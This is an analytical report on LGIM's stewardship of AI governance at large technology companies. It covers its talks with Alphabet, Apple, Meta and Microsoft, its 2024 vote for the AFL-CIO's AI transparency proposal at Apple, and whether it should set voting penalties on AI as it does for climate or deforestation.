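LGIM has held talks about AI with four large technology companies, and in February 2024 it publicly backed a shareholder proposal on AI at Apple against the board's advice. It has reported almost nothing about what the talks achieved. It has announced rules for voting against directors over climate, deforestation and several other subjects, but not over AI.

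In October 2023 LGIM promised to escalate its engagement with companies that fell short of its AI expectations, but admitted that limited disclosure would make these companies hard to identify at first. More disclosure was therefore the obvious first demand, and it was the subject of the Apple vote.

### Talks with four technology companies

The four companies are Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. LGIM describes them as the largest US technology firms that build AI systems as products, although Amazon also sells AI systems and was worth more than Meta at the time. Legal & General told pension savers that talks with all four continued in 2024. Neither account covers what LGIM asked each company to do or whether any agreed.

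LGIM describes other engagements in much more detail. In the same report on 2023, it lists its three objections to Aegon's move to Bermuda, dates its contacts with the company and explains what Aegon changed. In her foreword, Michelle Scrimgeour, then chief executive, named work on safe AI as one of the year's key initiatives and promised that LGIM would acknowledge where its efforts had not yet succeeded. The page on AI reports no successes or failures. Its only figures for individual companies are LGIM's general environmental, social and governance scores, which range from 56 for Alphabet to 73 for Microsoft and don't measure AI governance separately.

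This was reasonable at the end of 2023, when the expectations were less than three months old. LGIM's engagements typically last 18 to 36 months, and executives may be franker if they don't expect to read about the conversation later. But at that pace, talks that began in 2023 should have finished by late 2026. Unless LGIM reports results, clients cannot tell whether the four companies changed anything at its request.

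Apple is a partial exception, because LGIM did disclose that the company had turned down a request.

### The Apple vote

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, put forward a proposal for Apple's annual meeting on 28 February 2024. It wanted Apple to publish a transparency report on its use of AI in its business operations and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple could leave out proprietary information and keep the cost reasonable. The proposal's text appears in *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, in a database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network backed by the United Nations.

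The AFL-CIO's supporting statement raised concerns about biased personnel decisions, mass layoffs, invasions of privacy and fake media in elections, and cited the Hollywood strikes of 2023. It also argued that AI should not replace the creative work of professional writers. The resolution itself asked only for disclosure, so a shareholder could vote for it without accepting that view.

Apple tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, rejected the attempt, according to City A.M.'s *Apple faces major UK investor rebellion over lack of AI transparency*. Apple then urged shareholders to vote against it. gamestartup's *Major Shareholders Planning to Force Apple to Reveal Use of AI* (2024) quotes the company's objection that the report was "overly broad" and could harm its competitive position by revealing strategic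 plans.

The point about strategic plans is weak, since the AFL-CIO had allowed Apple to omit anything proprietary. The complaint about breadth is better, because a company of Apple's size uses AI in many ways, from sorting photographs to managing supplies, and the proposal did not specify which uses mattered. But that also left Apple free to decide what to cover.

LGIM met Apple before the vote. In its *Quarterly engagement report* (2024) for January to March, LGIM says Apple "did not commit to increasing transparency and disclosures around AI at this time". LGIM then announced, ahead of the vote, that it would support the proposal. On 26 February, McSherry (2024) reported in *Abrdn challenges Apple on artificial intelligence* that LGIM and abrdn, another British asset manager, would both vote in favour.

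LGIM's main reason was that Apple disclosed very little about how it managed AI risks and had published no principles to guide its use of AI. In a statement quoted in City A.M.'s *Legal and General hits out at Apple's plan*, LGIM said this put Apple behind its peers and exposed it to regulatory and other risks. The comparison had some basis, because Apple had not given the White House voluntary commitments on AI safety. Rathbones' *Apple*, a case study by a British wealth manager, points out that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all done so in July 2023. LGIM also argued that Apple was one of a few companies with "outsized influence" on how AI enters the economy.

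LGIM presented its vote on the AFL-CIO's proposal at Apple as an application of its published expectations, and the proposal does overlap with them. LGIM asks companies to disclose their governance policies and risk processes, which would normally include ethical guidelines. But the AFL-CIO did not ask Apple to name an accountable director, assess its products or offer a remedy for harm, so Apple could have published everything the proposal requested without meeting most of LGIM's expectations.

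The vote followed the recommendation of the proxy adviser ISS and was in line with LGIM's other votes on social issues in North America that quarter, when it backed 11 of the 14 shareholder proposals classed as "social". At the same Apple meeting, however, LGIM opposed a proposal for a report on viewpoint diversity in the company's employment policy, according to the UTC (UK) Pension Scheme's *Implementation Statement*.

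The AI proposal failed, with 37.5% of votes in favour. ESG Investor's *Apple AI Proposal Galvanises Investors* lists Norges Bank Investment Management and LGIM, then Apple's eighth and tenth largest shareholders, among the supporters. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar told ESG Investor that Vanguard, BlackRock and Berkshire Hathaway, which together held about a fifth of the shares, had probably not backed it. If all three voted against it and every other shareholder voted, about 47% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. That figure would be higher if turnout was lower, because the three would have cast a larger share of the vote.

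### What did the failed proposal achieve?

Shareholder proposals in the United States are usually advisory, so Apple's board could legally have ignored even a majority vote. A large minority can still pressure a board to respond, because the same shareholders vote on the directors every year. According to gamestartup, support above 30% is usually enough to get some response. Rathbones, which also voted for the proposal, expected Apple's board to talk to dissatisfied shareholders in the following months.

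LGIM's experience on other subjects suggests that the size of a vote does not reliably predict how a company will respond. LGIM reports that APA, an Australian energy company, promised a target for the emissions of its suppliers and customers after 20% of investors opposed its climate plan. APA told LGIM that the opposition had reinforced its decision.

Two larger or similar votes had less effect:

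- At McDonald's in 2023, 18% of votes went to a proposal on antibiotics in livestock that LGIM had co-filed. The company did not act on it, according to LGIM's *Quarterly engagement report* (2024) for April to June, and the SEC allowed McDonald's to exclude the same proposal in 2024.
- At Woodside, an Australian oil and gas company, 49% of votes went against the climate report in 2022. LGIM found no material changes in the next plan, which a majority of shareholders rejected in 2024.

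At the February meeting, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, promised to say more about generative AI later in the year. In June 2024 the company announced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features, and published four principles for developing AI responsibly. In July it joined the White House commitments. These steps addressed part of LGIM's complaint, since Apple now had public principles and had joined its peers in making the commitments.

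The vote probably had only a small effect, because Apple was about to launch its first major generative AI products and would have had to explain them to customers and regulators anyway. The four principles also concern what Apple builds, whereas the AFL-CIO had asked about its business operations, including personnel decisions. LGIM was still talking to Apple in 2024, but did not state in its summary for savers whether it was satisfied with the new material.

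### Other AI proposals

Shareholders have filed many other proposals on AI. LGIM's votes on those described below are unconfirmed, though its public voting record should show them. The Apple vote alone does not show that LGIM generally supports such proposals.

Several proposals were close to LGIM's own concerns. Arjuna Capital, an activist investor, led a campaign for companies to report on the risk that generative AI spreads false information. Its proposal at Microsoft won 21% support in December 2023, and versions at Meta and Alphabet followed in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The Alphabet version received 17.6%, according to PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*. Another Alphabet proposal, for an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights, received 18.6%, according to PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google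 Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

The proposal closest to LGIM's list was also at Alphabet. It would have changed the audit committee's written duties to make clear that it was responsible for overseeing AI. LGIM's first request is for a named board member or committee, so its vote on this proposal would be particularly informative. According to PRI, the proposal won only 7.4% of the vote.

LGIM could have opposed any of these proposals without abandoning its expectations. It might have decided that Alphabet's audit committee already did the job, or that a proposal was badly drafted. In March 2024 it voted against a climate proposal at the Swedish bank SEB because it considered the demand too vague, though it found the principles "broadly supportable". A vote against an AI proposal is therefore hard to interpret without LGIM's explanation, and a vote in favour may show only that LGIM wanted more information.

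LGIM's votes at Amazon and the entertainment companies would be useful to examine next. LGIM (2024) pre-declared a vote at Amazon in 2024, and Amazon faced an AI proposal that year, but the announcement may have concerned another subject. Daily Maverick reported that the AFL-CIO was also pressing Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery about AI. These companies mostly use AI rather than sell it, so LGIM's votes there would help show whether it applies its expectations to users of AI as well as makers.

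LGIM could also file an AI proposal itself, but it is not known to have done so. In 2024 it co-filed proposals on nutrition, living wages and climate lobbying, which it considered urgent.

### Penalties on other subjects

On several other subjects, LGIM tells companies in advance what will lead it to withdraw support from a director. The table gives examples from 2023, based on figures from LGIM and its annual report.

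| Subject | What triggers a vote against the company | Companies affected in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Missing minimum standards under the Climate Impact Pledge | 342 |
| Dual-class shares in the US | Unequal voting rights with no time limit and no regular shareholder vote on keeping them | 265 |
| Deforestation | No policy or programme, in sectors where the risk is high | Over 100 |
| Women in senior management | An all-male executive team at a FTSE 100 or S&P 500 company | 75 |
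| AI | No published trigger | No published figure |

LGIM needs little information to penalise a company under its deforestation rule. It uses scores from Sustainalytics, a data provider. If a company in a relevant sector scores zero for either its policy or its programme, LGIM votes against the board chair where it can. In April 2024 it wrote to companies to warn them of their results, and it identified 119 for sanctions that year. The rule mostly affects companies that have done nothing, and a company with a weak policy may pass.

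Votes against directors rarely remove them. In January 2024 LGIM opposed Benjamin Carson's re-election at the American housebuilder DR Horton because the company had no women on its executive team. LGIM had written to DR Horton in 2023 to explain this rule. Carson kept his seat with 86% of the vote. The penalty is mainly public embarrassment, and it depends on other investors joining in.

The AI policies of Railpen and the San Francisco and Vermont pension funds, described earlier, allow for votes against directors after serious harm, whereas LGIM's deforestation rule applies before any harm has occurred. Waiting for harm avoids punishing a company just for poor paperwork. But by then the damage has happened, and an investor may struggle to prove that weak oversight caused it.

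### Should LGIM threaten a penalty?

The best argument for talking to companies before sanctioning them is that LGIM could easily punish the wrong ones. Data on AI governance were poor in 2023, and even simple data can mislead, as LGIM found when it planned a sanction at Mastercard and then dropped it. LGIM usually gives companies time to meet a new expectation before it votes against them. Dialogue also suits the makers of AI because they are few enough for LGIM to meet them all and ask detailed questions that no scoring system would cover.

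A penalty could also encourage box-ticking. If LGIM voted against every chair whose company had no AI committee, many companies would add AI to an existing committee's duties and change nothing else.

Even so, the case for a limited penalty is now stronger. LGIM's talks with Apple produced no commitment before the vote, and LGIM will never have time to discuss AI seriously with most of the companies it holds. It could inform all of them of a published rule by letter. Directors would also know from the rule what to fix, which they can't learn from the promise to "escalate". Even box-ticking would be an improvement at a company where nobody on the board is responsible for AI.

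LGIM could start with companies that make AI or rely on it heavily, and require only a named board member or committee and a published AI policy, both of which are easy to check. It could give companies a year's notice and discuss harder subjects, such as the quality of a risk assessment, in private. It could also add a harm-based rule like Railpen's to cover companies that have the right documents but ignore them.

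### Founders' control and unlisted developers

Neither approach gives LGIM much power at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders hold shares with extra votes. Alphabet's class B shares carry ten votes each. In 2026 they made up 6.9% of its shares but 58.9% of the voting power, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together controlled 52.7% of the voting power. All ten shareholder proposals at that year's meeting failed, and none could have passed without the founders' consent. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta.

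The overall vote results at these companies therefore understate support among outside shareholders. Class B shares could account for about 65% of the votes cast at Alphabet's 2026 meeting. If the proportion was similar in 2024 and every class B holder opposed the AI proposals, the proposals on misinformation and human rights each won roughly half of the other votes, while the proposal on board oversight won only about a fifth. Founder control therefore does not explain the poor result of the board oversight proposal.

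Railpen blames Meta's share structure for the failure of similar proposals at the company, and has said in advance that it will support a proposal that Meta publish voting results by share class from 2027. This would show the board and everyone else how outside shareholders voted, though it would not give those shareholders more power.

Votes against directors have the same weakness. Railpen (2023) said it would oppose two Alphabet directors after failing to get a dialogue with the company, and complained that repeated votes against directors had brought no adequate response. LGIM probably already opposes a senior director at both Alphabet and Meta under its policy on dual-class shares. If it also wanted to vote against a director over AI, it would need to choose a different one, such as the head of the committee that oversees AI, or the company might not notice the difference.

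LGIM has even less influence over a developer with no listed shares. When it published the AI list in October 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so its index funds could not buy their shares and it had no vote at either company. It could bring up their conduct only indirectly, for example by asking Microsoft about its investment in OpenAI, or Amazon and Alphabet about theirs in Anthropic.
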